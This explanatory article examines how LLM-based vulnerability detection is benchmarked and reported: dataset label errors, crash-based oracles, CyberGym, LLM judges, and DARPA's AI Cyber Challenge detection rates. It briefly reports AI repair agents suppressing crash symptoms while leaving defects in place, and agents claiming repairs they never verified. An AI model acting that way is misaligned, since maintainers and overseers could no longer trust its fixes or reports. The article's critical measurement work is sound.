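# Benchmarking automated vulnerability detection with large language models

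## How language models look for vulnerabilities and how their results are reported

Automated vulnerability detection is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Programmers have had tools for this for decades, and since about 2024 they have also used large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By 2026 LLMs were finding thousands of flaws in widely used programs. Developers report results mainly as a detection rate, which is the share of the known vulnerabilities in a test set that a system finds, or as a count of "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. Announcements often include both figures, although they rest on quite different evidence.

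### Vulnerabilities and the CVE catalogue

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. A classic example is a missing length check. A program might reserve 32 bytes of memory for a value from a file, then copy the value in without checking that it fits. The flaw can go unnoticed for years because ordinary files hold short values. But a 40-byte value makes the program write eight bytes past the end of the reserved space. The overwritten data may be unimportant, but if it includes the address at which the program will continue running, whoever wrote the file can crash the program or perhaps take control of it. Adding a length check fixes the flaw. Anthropic (2026), a public dashboard of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, lists a real example in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The program copied data into a 32-byte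 buffer without limiting its length, a flaw rated low in severity.

Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. A missing check on an input file does little security harm if the only person who can supply the file already controls the machine. LLMs in particular have trouble with this distinction. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he called AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context (Stenberg, 2026).

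A flaw that qualifies may receive an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue is an incomplete count of the flaws people have found, because maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing an entry. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 new flaws that maintainers confirmed and fixed, two of which have CVE numbers.

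### Static analysers, fuzzers and agents

A static analyser looks for flaws in code without running it. Some analysers run queries written by an engineer, such as one that finds every copy whose length comes from outside the program and is not checked first. Others approximate the range of values each variable could hold at each line, and flag the lines where a value could exceed its limit. Both kinds can cover code that rarely runs, but they also raise false alarms, which are reports of vulnerabilities that are not real. In the 32-byte example, the length check may be in another function that always runs first, and an analyser that fails to connect the two will flag a safe copy. According to Sheng and colleagues, analysers produce too many false alarms for people to review by hand.

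Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. It needs a harness, a small program that feeds each input to one part of the software under test, such as the function that decodes an image. Modern fuzzers randomly change existing inputs and prioritize those that reach new code. Many errors do not crash a program by themselves, so engineers compile it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report certain kinds of error. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside reserved memory and use of memory the program has already freed, while MemorySanitizer catches reads of memory the program never filled. Each failure comes with the input that caused it, so anyone can reproduce it.

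Fuzzers also miss some vulnerabilities. Random changes to an input rarely produce a valid checksum or the right sequence of messages in a network handshake, so the code that runs after these checks stays largely untested. Memory sanitizers don't detect login bypasses that cause no memory error. Anthropic's list includes a complete login bypass of this kind in the chat server Rocket.Chat.

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads code, requests an action such as a search or a test run, receives the output and requests the next action. The tools, prompts and control program around the model make up its scaffold. Stenberg says that, unlike curl's older analysers, such tools can examine code that will not build on the machine at hand, follow it into the libraries it depends on, use knowledge of network protocols, take the programmers' comments into account,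 and write a test that reproduces the problem. They can also fabricate details. One report he analysed named a function that did not exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. By his account, such reports had become rare at curl by September 2026, and the burden now came from large numbers of good reports.

Developers increasingly combine all three methods. FuzzingBrain V2, an academic system from Texas A&M University, begins with static analysis, which maps the calls between functions and identifies the functions each harness can reach. Agents then examine the reachable functions one at a time and write a structured description of each "suspicious point". In one example, a function in libpng, a library for reading PNG images, copies a row of pixels without checking that the destination has room for it. Another agent traces the paths that lead to the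 suspicious code and looks for checks that would make it safe. If it finds none, a further agent crafts inputs with a fuzzer's help and runs them under a sanitizer. Sheng and colleagues accept a report only if an input makes the program fail. This requirement removes invented flaws, but it also excludes real flaws that don't cause such a failure, such as the Rocket.Chat login bypass.

Other combinations give the model a smaller role, such as writing harnesses for a conventional fuzzer or separating an analyser's false alarms from its real findings. In all these designs, the result measures the performance of the whole system. FuzzingBrain V2 uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for different steps, so its score cannot be credited to any one of them.

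### Discovery, validation, exploitation and patching

Public claims about AI and software security cover four different tasks that headlines often merge. Discovery means finding a flaw without a hint about where it is. Validation means deciding whether a suspected flaw is real, usually by producing a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers it. Exploitation means using the flaw for an attacker's purpose. Patching means writing a repair that removes the cause without breaking the program. In the example of the 32-byte buffer, discovery is noticing that the copy has no length check, and validation is producing a file with a 40-byte value that stops the program under a sanitizer. Exploitation would require choosing the contents of the extra bytes far more carefully, and patching is adding the missing length comparison.

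Not all researchers divide the tasks in the same way. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with co-authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a working exploit as one way to validate a flaw and treats checking a patch as a separate task. The research group Epoch AI separates exploitation from discovery, and the distinction matters in its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, said that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and restricted it to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index made from these benchmarks. In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for discovery in source code on which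 leading models still scored well below the maximum, and it left open how large an advance the model was at that task. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

A benchmark can use real vulnerabilities without testing whether a model can discover them. CyberGym contains 1,507 historical flaws, but the model receives a description of each and has to produce an input that crashes the program. A high score is evidence that the model can validate flaws described to it, but leaves open whether it would have found them unprompted.

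Detection rates and zero-day counts concern discovery and validation. Exploitation and patching need measures of their own.

### Three kinds of evidence

Many early tests of machine learning for vulnerability detection used pieces of code, often single functions, each labelled as vulnerable or safe. The system classifies each piece, and the tester uses the labels to compute the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real. These tests are easy to run and score. But the system isn't given the rest of the program, which may contain the check that makes a copy operation safe. Sheng and colleagues also object that most work in this tradition treats detection as classification and produces no input that would reproduce the flaw.

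Testing on whole projects with known flaws comes closer to the real task. The tester hands over a complete codebase and keeps a list of vulnerabilities in it. Some are historical flaws, present because the tester uses a version of the software from before they were repaired. Others are planted deliberately, as the organisers did for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. On a set of 40 flaws from the competition's 2025 final, FuzzingBrain V2 found 36, a detection rate of 90%. That rate covers only the flaws on the list. A large project may well contain others that the tester does not know about, so a report that matches nothing on the list could be a false alarm or a genuine discovery, and somebody has to examine it before calculating precision.

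New finds in live software are the most direct evidence that a system is useful, and they cannot yield a detection rate at all. The rate is the number of flaws found divided by the number found plus the number missed, and in live software nobody knows how many were missed. The 29 fixed flaws that Sheng and colleagues report came from 12 open-source projects. If those projects had 33 flaws between them, the system found nearly nine in ten. If they had 1,000, it found about 3%. (The paper's introduction gives a larger count, 41 flaws in 19 projects, and the same difficulty applies.)

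Precision can still be measured, because people can check each report that a system delivers. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision for this reason. The result depends on which reports people check, though, and a live programme produces several totals that could each be mistaken for the number of vulnerabilities found. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before any review. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, more than half of them without that outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. The 94.2% precision applies only to the reviewed findings. Anthropic gives priority to the more severe ones, so precision among the remaining 31,590 candidates may be higher or lower. Trail of Bits, a security firm with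 a similar programme, has smaller totals that also shrink at each stage: 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 reported and confirmed, and 466 fixes merged.

Totals can also fall. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

Even a reliable count of vulnerabilities is little evidence of a model's skill unless we know how much effort went into finding them. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search at the same time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

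### Disclosures in late 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE entries from January to October 2026, including 16,949 in October, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. At most 2.8% of the entries in any quarter name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes a majority of the surge to AI (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). AI laboratories set thresholds for cyber capability that determine which safeguards a model needs before release. Anthropic opened a Mythos-class model to the public in June only with safeguards (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*), and OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra before releasing it with a warning about its cyber abilities (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Defenders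 need to know how much checking a tool's findings will cost. Stenberg cites an estimate by the company Contrast Security for one large business application, where a scan cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings; at half an hour each, reviewing them would take $128,000 of engineers' time. Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, have to check whatever strangers send. A popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and by March some were getting hundreds at once (Axios, 2026, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*). In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before maintainers had to, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

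## What counts as detecting a vulnerability

Testers use different rules for what counts as detecting a vulnerability. Some accept the one-word answer "vulnerable", while others require an input that makes the program fail. The same system can therefore have a high detection rate under one rule and a low rate under another.

### From a verdict to a working input

GraphicsMagick, a program for converting images, once had a flaw in the function that reads MNG animations. An MNG file is a series of data blocks called chunks, and one type of chunk controls loops in the animation. The function did not check that this chunk held at least five bytes, so if the chunk was shorter, the program read past the end of the memory reserved for it.

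At minimum, a system must label the function vulnerable. That label may be right by luck, because the function handles other chunks too and the system may have flagged a harmless line in the code for one of them. A more useful result identifies the location, here the lines that read the loop chunk. The system can still be wrong about the cause, for example by warning that a huge loop count would overflow a counter. A better result identifies the real cause, the missing length check. The strictest rule also requires a file that triggers the flaw.

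Knowing the cause of a flaw doesn't guarantee success at this last step. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a description of the GraphicsMagick flaw that named both the function and the short chunk. The first file the agent built did not crash the program, but the next one, with a zero byte added, did.

A triggering input is the best proof that something is wrong, but a maintainer also needs to know the cause. A fuzzer can produce a crashing file without identifying the cause, and the line where a program fails may be far from the programmer's mistake. Repair agents often have trouble tracing a crash to that mistake. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, found that agents given a crash sometimes suppressed the symptom and left the underlying defect in place.

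Academic research has mostly tested the weakest claim a detector can make, which is that a piece of code is vulnerable. In *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 highly cited works on machine learning for vulnerability detection. In 86% of them the system gives only a yes-or-no answer, and in 63% it receives a single function and judges it as a whole. Ristea and colleagues argue that a useful detection also supplies the type of flaw, the affected lines, the conditions that trigger it and the path the program takes to reach it. The "suspicious points" in FuzzingBrain V2 include much of this, but they identify a location by the program's logic, such as "the else branch after this check", because language models often invent exact line numbers.

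To score any of these claims, a tester needs an oracle, a way to check whether a reported vulnerability is real. The oracle may be a stored label, a crash, a comparison between two versions of the program, or another language model's assessment.

### Labels on functions

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand costs too much, so most dataset builders rely on past repairs. They collect commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed a vulnerability, then label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the new versions and untouched functions as safe. This mislabels some functions because programmers often make unrelated changes in the same commit. For example, someone who adds a missing length check to one function may also rename a variable in a second and tidy up a third, and the old versions of all three are then labelled as vulnerable.

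Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined 70 random samples from each of four datasets. Among functions labelled vulnerable, they judged the label wrong for 20% in Devign, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. D2A had the highest error rate because its labels come from a static analyser's warnings, over 97% of which belong to the tool's least reliable class. The fourth dataset, Juliet, consists of small artificial programs, and none of its 70 samples was wrongly labelled.

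Croft and colleagues did not check the "safe" labels, because no method can prove that code has no flaws. In these datasets, "safe" often means only that nobody had reported a problem. Big-Vul contains identical functions with opposite labels, because the dataset's rule marked an earlier copy as safe before programmers discovered the flaw.

Duplicates cause a different error. If near-identical functions appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recalling the answer. Croft and colleagues put duplication at 17 to 99% in their abstract, although their detailed figures run from 10% in Devign to 98% in D2A. When they removed the overlap from D2A, the detection rate of the model they tested fell from 63% to 5%. The same step made almost no difference on Big-Vul, so a high duplication rate is a reason to rerun a test but doesn't by itself show that a score is wrong. Yadav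 (2025), in *R+R*, found a similar drop in the related task of repair, where one model's accuracy fell from a reported 44% to 9% after Yadav removed the test's duplicates from its training data.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built a dataset called PrimeVul to correct these faults. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 labelled safe. A function enters as vulnerable under either of two rules:

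- It is the only function that a security fix changed. In a manual check, 86% of labels made this way were correct.
- The flaw's description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or names its file and the fix changed no other function there. Of these labels, 92% were correct.

Ding and colleagues also removed copies that differ only in spacing, and trained models on older code than they tested them on.

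Ding and colleagues also rechecked older datasets. They judged only 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels correct, whereas Croft and colleagues had accepted 80%. Samples of 50 and 70 are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two teams used different criteria. Croft and colleagues asked whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw, and counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues asked whether the commit fixed a security flaw and whether the labelled function contained it. Ground truth, meaning the answers against which a test is scored, therefore depends on the labeller's criterion as well as their care.

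PrimeVul also provides 5,480 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model that has merely learned that image parsers tend to have flaws will give both the same verdict. For each pair, a model can label both functions correctly, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or get both wrong. Tossing a coin for each function would label both correctly in a quarter of the pairs. StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, did so in 2.3% of pairs and called both functions safe in 88.3%.

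The best-known result from that study is a fall in F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate. StarCoder2, when trained on Big-Vul, scored 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score to 18.05%. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4. These scores are too old to show what models could do in late 2026.

Function-level tests have not provided a reliable measure of progress since. Ristea and colleagues plotted reported F1 scores on the three most popular datasets and found no clear upward trend. They note that the scores are hard to compare because researchers split and clean the data differently. Their collection of papers also stops in September 2024, before the current agents. Better labels can't fully fix these tests, because some flaws that Ding and colleagues found arise from several functions together, and no label on a single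 function would be right for them. Correctly labeled data can also contain hints. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that file names in Juliet include the type of flaw.

Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions remain an easy way to test whether a model can tell the two apart. But an agent that can look up the calling code faces a different task, and its score on single functions is weak evidence of how well it will do on a whole program.

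### A crash

Sheng and colleagues dispense with labels and define a vulnerability by what happens when the program runs. For a program *P*, a location *v* in its code and the set *V(P)* of vulnerable locations, their definition is:

$$v \in V(P) \iff \exists i : \forall\, \text{run},\ \text{loc}(\text{crash}(\text{exec}(P,i))) = v$$

A location *v* is vulnerable if and only if some input *i* causes a sanitizer-detectable crash there on every run. In the GraphicsMagick example, *i* is the file with the short chunk and *v* is the line that reads too far.

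An invented flaw cannot pass a crash test, and a single crashing input is enough to confirm that a reported location is vulnerable. However, the test can never refute a report, because even after a thousand harmless inputs, the next might cause a crash.

The result also depends on the harness, which the formula leaves out. Sheng and colleagues describe a mature library for processing Unicode text. Its existing harness called a conversion function that always reserved enough memory for the output. A variant of the function that lets the caller supply the memory wrote some bytes before checking that they would fit. No input to the old harness could reach this mistake, so the definition would have classed the faulty line as safe. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a new harness that supplied very little memory, and confirmed an overflow within 12 minutes.

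Many serious flaws, like the Rocket.Chat login bypass, cause no crash under any harness. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) lists logic errors, injection flaws, concurrency bugs and web security problems among those that memory sanitizers miss. The definition also requires a crash every time, but a concurrency bug that depends on timing may appear in one run out of a thousand.

Testers can detect more kinds of vulnerability by adding checks for other forbidden behaviour. The AI Cyber Challenge included path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the permitted folder, and command injection, in which the program runs the attacker's text as a command. For each new check, someone must still specify in advance what the program must never do. Detecting a login bypass, for example, requires a specification of who should have access, which a general-purpose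 sanitizer does not have.

The definition is too broad in another way. It doesn't mention an attacker, so it also counts crashes that are bugs but not vulnerabilities.

### A crash that the repair removes

When a test concerns one particular flaw, a crash alone doesn't show that an agent found it, because large programs contain many flaws and the agent may have triggered a different one. CyberGym therefore checks the agent's input against two versions of the program, from just before and just after the flaw was repaired. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the earlier version's code, and its input counts if it crashes the earlier version under a sanitizer but doesn't crash the later one. The benchmark's historical flaws come from 188 projects and the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

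The second condition matters in practice because 759 inputs in Wang and colleagues' original experiments also crashed the repaired version. When they ran these inputs on the latest version of each program, 35 still caused a crash. They analyzed these manually and found nine distinct flaws that nobody had reported. Other inputs showed that 18 past repairs were incomplete.

This comparison can also give wrong results. An agent gets no credit for finding an unknown flaw, which is fair in a test of reproduction but would be odd in a test of discovery. If a repair is incomplete, an input that triggers the right flaw can crash both versions and fail. Wang and colleagues corrected the 18 cases they knew of by using a later version with a complete repair. An input that triggers a different flaw could also pass if the repair happened to block the route to that flaw. They reduced this risk by discarding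 commits that described more than one fix.

CyberGym no longer separates the best models. The top score in the 2025 experiments was 22%, but in June 2026 Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify a flaw, which puts the realistic maximum near 95%. According to Anthropic figures that Epoch AI cites, frontier models already produce a crash in at least 95% of tasks if any crash counts. Epoch AI also suspects that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw earns credit, so some of the remaining failures may come from agents that found a different real flaw and stopped.

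Shi and colleagues removed the description. In CyberGym-E2E, an agent receives a whole project and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The researchers then run the original crashing input from the historical record on the repaired program. If the program no longer crashes, they conclude that the agent found the intended flaw. The table gives results for models from early 2026 on 920 tasks. Except in the last row, each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

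| Model | Caused any crash | Also repaired it and passed the project's tests | Also stopped the original crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

A developer could truthfully report GPT-5.4's result as 68% or 22%, depending on what counts as detection. The definition also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 20 points if any crash counts, but by less than two if the crash must come from the intended flaw. Without a cost limit, Opus 4.6 is slightly behind GPT-5.4 if any crash counts and ahead if only the intended flaw does.

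Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as successes because a different flaw is still a flaw. This makes sense for judging whether an agent is useful, but a detection rate is the share of known vulnerabilities that an agent finds, and only the last column approximates that. The column requires a successful repair as well as a discovery, so a find would not be counted if the agent identified the right flaw but repaired it too narrowly. The agents also had no reason to keep looking after finding one flaw. Shi and colleagues suggest that asking for as many flaws as possible would produce more matches.

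### A language model as judge

Some questions have no mechanical test, and developers increasingly give them to another language model. In ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits, a program checks whether the agent obtained a secret string, and a model judges whether it used the assigned flaw to do so. CyberGym used GPT-4.1 to filter out vague descriptions. Human reviewers checked 300 of its decisions and measured its precision at 96%, which fits well with Epoch AI's estimate that about 5% of the descriptions are unusable.

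Judging whether a flaw is real is harder. The AI Cyber Challenge gave its finalists 13 reports in the style of a static analyser, eight valid and five invalid. Two teams that relied mainly on a model to judge the reports got 10 and 9 right. Calling every report valid would have got 8 right, so with so few reports these results are hardly better than no judgement at all. Three other teams accepted a report only if it matched a crash they had produced. This method could not identify the five invalid reports, for the reason given above, and Team Atlanta, the overall winner, wrongly matched crashes to two of them.

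A judge's mistakes also depend on how strict its instructions are. In FuzzingBrain V2, a model reviews suspicious points before the system tries to trigger them, and is told to reject a point only when completely certain. In the test on 40 flaws, it passed 96 points and rejected 938. It passed 35 of the 36 flaws that the system eventually confirmed and wrongly rejected the other, which was in the network analyser Wireshark. The system still found that flaw because it also generates fuzzing inputs around rejected points. Lenient instructions do little harm when a crash test follows, but they would let many false alarms through if the model's verdict were final.

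Korda and Evron, of the security company Knostic, use a model to judge flaws that don't crash the program. Their tool, OpenAnt, gives the model the role of a remote attacker who has only a web browser and no administrator password. An attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker. Unlike the crash definition, this one takes the attacker into account. Another model then writes a test that attempts the attack in an isolated environment and reports whether it worked.

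A test that runs is better evidence than an opinion, but here a model writes both the attack and the code that checks whether it worked. If the model is wrong about what the program should allow, the test can count permitted behaviour as a flaw. The agents' own statements cannot replace an independent check, as Shi and colleagues saw agents claim successful repairs that they had never verified.

### Hard cases from the AI Cyber Challenge

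The final of the AI Cyber Challenge had 63 scored flaws, most of them planted. The organisers accepted a discovery only if the submitted input made the program fail. For several flaws, the outcome still depended on details of how a team applied this seemingly clear rule.

One vulnerability was in systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers. The triggering input doesn't crash the program until it is run a second time. The organisers ran every input 100 times by default, so they would have accepted this one. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems that tried an input only once threw away valid proofs.

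Under the formula, this location is vulnerable if a "run" means a session of 100 executions, but not if it means a single execution, because the first execution does not crash. FuzzingBrain V2 missed this flaw, but it also ran out of time, so the definition may not be the reason. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes one input for each flaw and can't represent an attack in which one request corrupts the program's state and a later one causes the crash.

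Another case was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space the program set aside for it. AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses, so it doesn't report arithmetic errors. Detecting this flaw requires UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the flaw correctly. FuzzingBrain V2 later found it in an experiment where Sheng and colleagues supplied the right harness and sanitizer for each flaw.

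The verdict for the same program and input can change with the sanitizer or the number of executions, so a detection rate based on crashes is hard to interpret unless the tester reports both.

### Five flaws or one

The proxy program shadowsocks-libev contained five planted overflows in one JSON-parsing function. They are of the same type and differ only in the line where they occur. Many systems group crashes by function to avoid reporting the same flaw repeatedly, and those systems merged the five into one. The organisers counted each overflow separately, so a system that reported only one got credit for a fifth of them.

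The five overflows could reasonably be counted as one vulnerability or as five. They repeat one mistake, and some systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together. Three teams fixed overflows that they had no input to trigger. A maintainer might treat all five as one report and fix them in an afternoon. But each place needs its own check, and a programmer who repairs only four leaves the program open to attack. Finding one also does not guarantee finding the rest. FuzzingBrain V2 triggered four and missed the fifth. A version without the reviewing model did find it, and Sheng and colleagues think this was probably because it got past another flaw that had been blocking the way.

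Five is therefore the better count for a test of thoroughness, as long as nobody treats the five as independent evidence of skill. Counting the five overflows as one flaw would change FuzzingBrain V2's 90% detection rate only slightly, to 92% if finding any of them is enough and 89% if the system must find them all. The choice matters far more in a count of zero-days, where the same discovery could add either one or five to the total.

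Grouping can also merge flaws that have little in common. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox could reach four flaws that made the program run too long and two that exhausted its memory. Timeouts leave almost identical traces, so the systems' filters treated different flaws as duplicates. One timeout also kept recurring and stopped fuzzers from reaching two of the other flaws. Without a filter, one flaw can just as easily be counted as many. After a crash disabled its main scheduler, team Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs, all for a single flaw.

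Four of the finalists instead grouped crashes by repair, looking for the smallest set of patches that would stop every crashing input they had. This comes closer to counting causes, because it can connect crashes that look different and separate those that look alike. But the count depends on how broad each patch is. The five overflows in the shadowsocks function count as one flaw if a single patch checks every write, or as five if each gets its own one-line patch.

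## Detection rates in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA announced that AI systems had found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. It later raised the figure to 86%, although the systems had found no additional vulnerabilities. Both figures combine the results of seven systems, none of which found more than 68% by itself.

### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered the contest and seven reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system", DARPA's term for a program that finds and repairs flaws without human help. The final ran for about 143 hours. Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, so nobody could step in if one crashed. The systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved LLM services and whatever they needed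 to build the software.

The scored part had 48 challenges based on 24 open-source projects, ranging in size from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Zhang and colleagues count 63 vulnerabilities in these challenges, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers supplied harnesses for all 48 and did not score five other challenges that had none.

The challenges came in two modes. In 16 of them, which contained 33 of the 63 flaws, a system had to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a project together with a proposed change to the code, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. A change might expose a flaw by, for instance, switching on a feature whose code had always been faulty. The changes that carried flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. They gave the systems a strong hint about where to look for the remaining 30 flaws,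 which makes the task easier than searching a whole project.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs. No team used its full allowance. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,000 in total, and Lacrosse, which came last, spent less than $8,000.

An input that triggered a flaw earned up to two points, and a working patch up to six. A correct verdict on one of the organisers' static-analysis reports earned up to one. The value of each fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams could gain up to seven more points by correctly linking an input, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw, but a wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. DARPA then multiplied a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy factor:

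$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

Here *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions on that challenge that were correct. The penalty was mild unless most submissions were wrong. A team with half its submissions correct kept 94% of its points, and one with 40% correct kept 87%. Inputs that failed to reproduce a crash lowered *r*, but duplicate inputs for the same real flaw did not.

The final score is a poor measure of how well a team detected flaws. Team Atlanta, the winner, earned only 80 of its 393 points for finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for finding flaws, the second most, but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

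### Why 77% became 86%

DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives a detection rate of 86% and a patching rate of 68%. These percentages are consistent with the same counts out of a total of 63 vulnerabilities instead of 70.

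DARPA's only explanation is an editor's note that the competition's administrator settled on 63 vulnerabilities "upon further review". The number found stayed at 54, so the correction cut the number of missed vulnerabilities by seven and raised the detection rate by nearly nine percentage points.

DARPA may have had a good reason to remove the seven flaws. Under its rules, the organisers drew up the list of vulnerabilities after the round, using their own inputs and patches as well as the teams' submissions. The five challenges without harnesses could also explain the difference. Carney's slides list 53 challenges, including those five, whereas the 63 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list all come from the other 48. If the seven missing flaws were in challenges without a harness, no team could have scored by finding them, and 63 is the fairer denominator. This is only a guess, because DARPA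 has not said which seven it removed.

DARPA writes that teams "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but they patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80%. The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities. The choice of denominator also affects the comparison in the same sentence, which says the rate rose from 25% at the 2024 semifinal.

| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
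|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Patched, out of all flaws | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, out of flaws found | 15 of 22 (68%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

The share of all flaws that the teams patched nearly tripled, mostly because they found more flaws to patch. The share of found flaws that they patched, which is the rate DARPA's wording describes, rose from 68% to 80%.

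### One rate for seven systems

A flaw counts towards the 86% if any of the seven systems found it. This pooled rate can be much higher than any single system's rate. If seven systems each found half the flaws, independently of one another, the chance of all seven missing a given flaw would be (1/2)⁷, or less than 1%, so together they would find over 99%. Real systems tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the gain smaller. Somebody who installs one of these systems gets only that system's detection rate, and running all seven in the final cost about $359,000.

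Zhang and colleagues' published results allow a rough estimate for each team. They list how many distinct inputs each team submitted as proof of a vulnerability and what share were correct. Multiplying the two gives the team's confirmed finds. These totals include zero-days, which were not among the 63, so the last column gives an upper bound for each team.

| Team | Final place | Confirmed finds, including zero-days | Highest possible detection rate |
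|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 43 | 68% |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 28 | 44% |
| Theori | 3 | 34 | 54% |
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | 28 | 44% |
| Shellphish | 5 | 28 | 44% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 41 | 65% |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 1 | 2% |

The true rates are somewhat lower. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists six of the team's 28 finds as zero-days. Excluding those leaves 22 of 63, or 35%. Team Atlanta found more zero-days than any other team, so its true rate must also be below 68%.

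Trail of Bits (2025) confirms its own total of 28 and adds that its system, Buttercup, had "greater than 90% accuracy". That figure is the share of Buttercup's submissions that were correct, so it is closer to precision than to a detection rate. At least one of the 28 was a zero-day, so Buttercup found at most 43% of the known flaws.

### The rise since the semifinal

DARPA presents the increase from 37% to 86% as a sign of how far the technology advanced in a year. The rise is more impressive because the semifinal figure combined the finds of nearly 40 systems (DARPA, 2024) and the final figure combined those of only seven. With fewer systems searching, the combined rate should have fallen if nothing else had changed.

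Much else changed between the semifinal and the final. The semifinal used five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The final used 24, with a new set of flaws. In the semifinal the systems ran in a tightly restricted environment, while finalists set up their own cloud systems. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes longer analysis times, more resources and a wider choice of commercial models. Finalists also had three unscored practice rounds, in which teams and organisers found and fixed problems. The sponsoring AI companies gave each finalist at least ten times as much in model credits as they had given teams for the semifinal.

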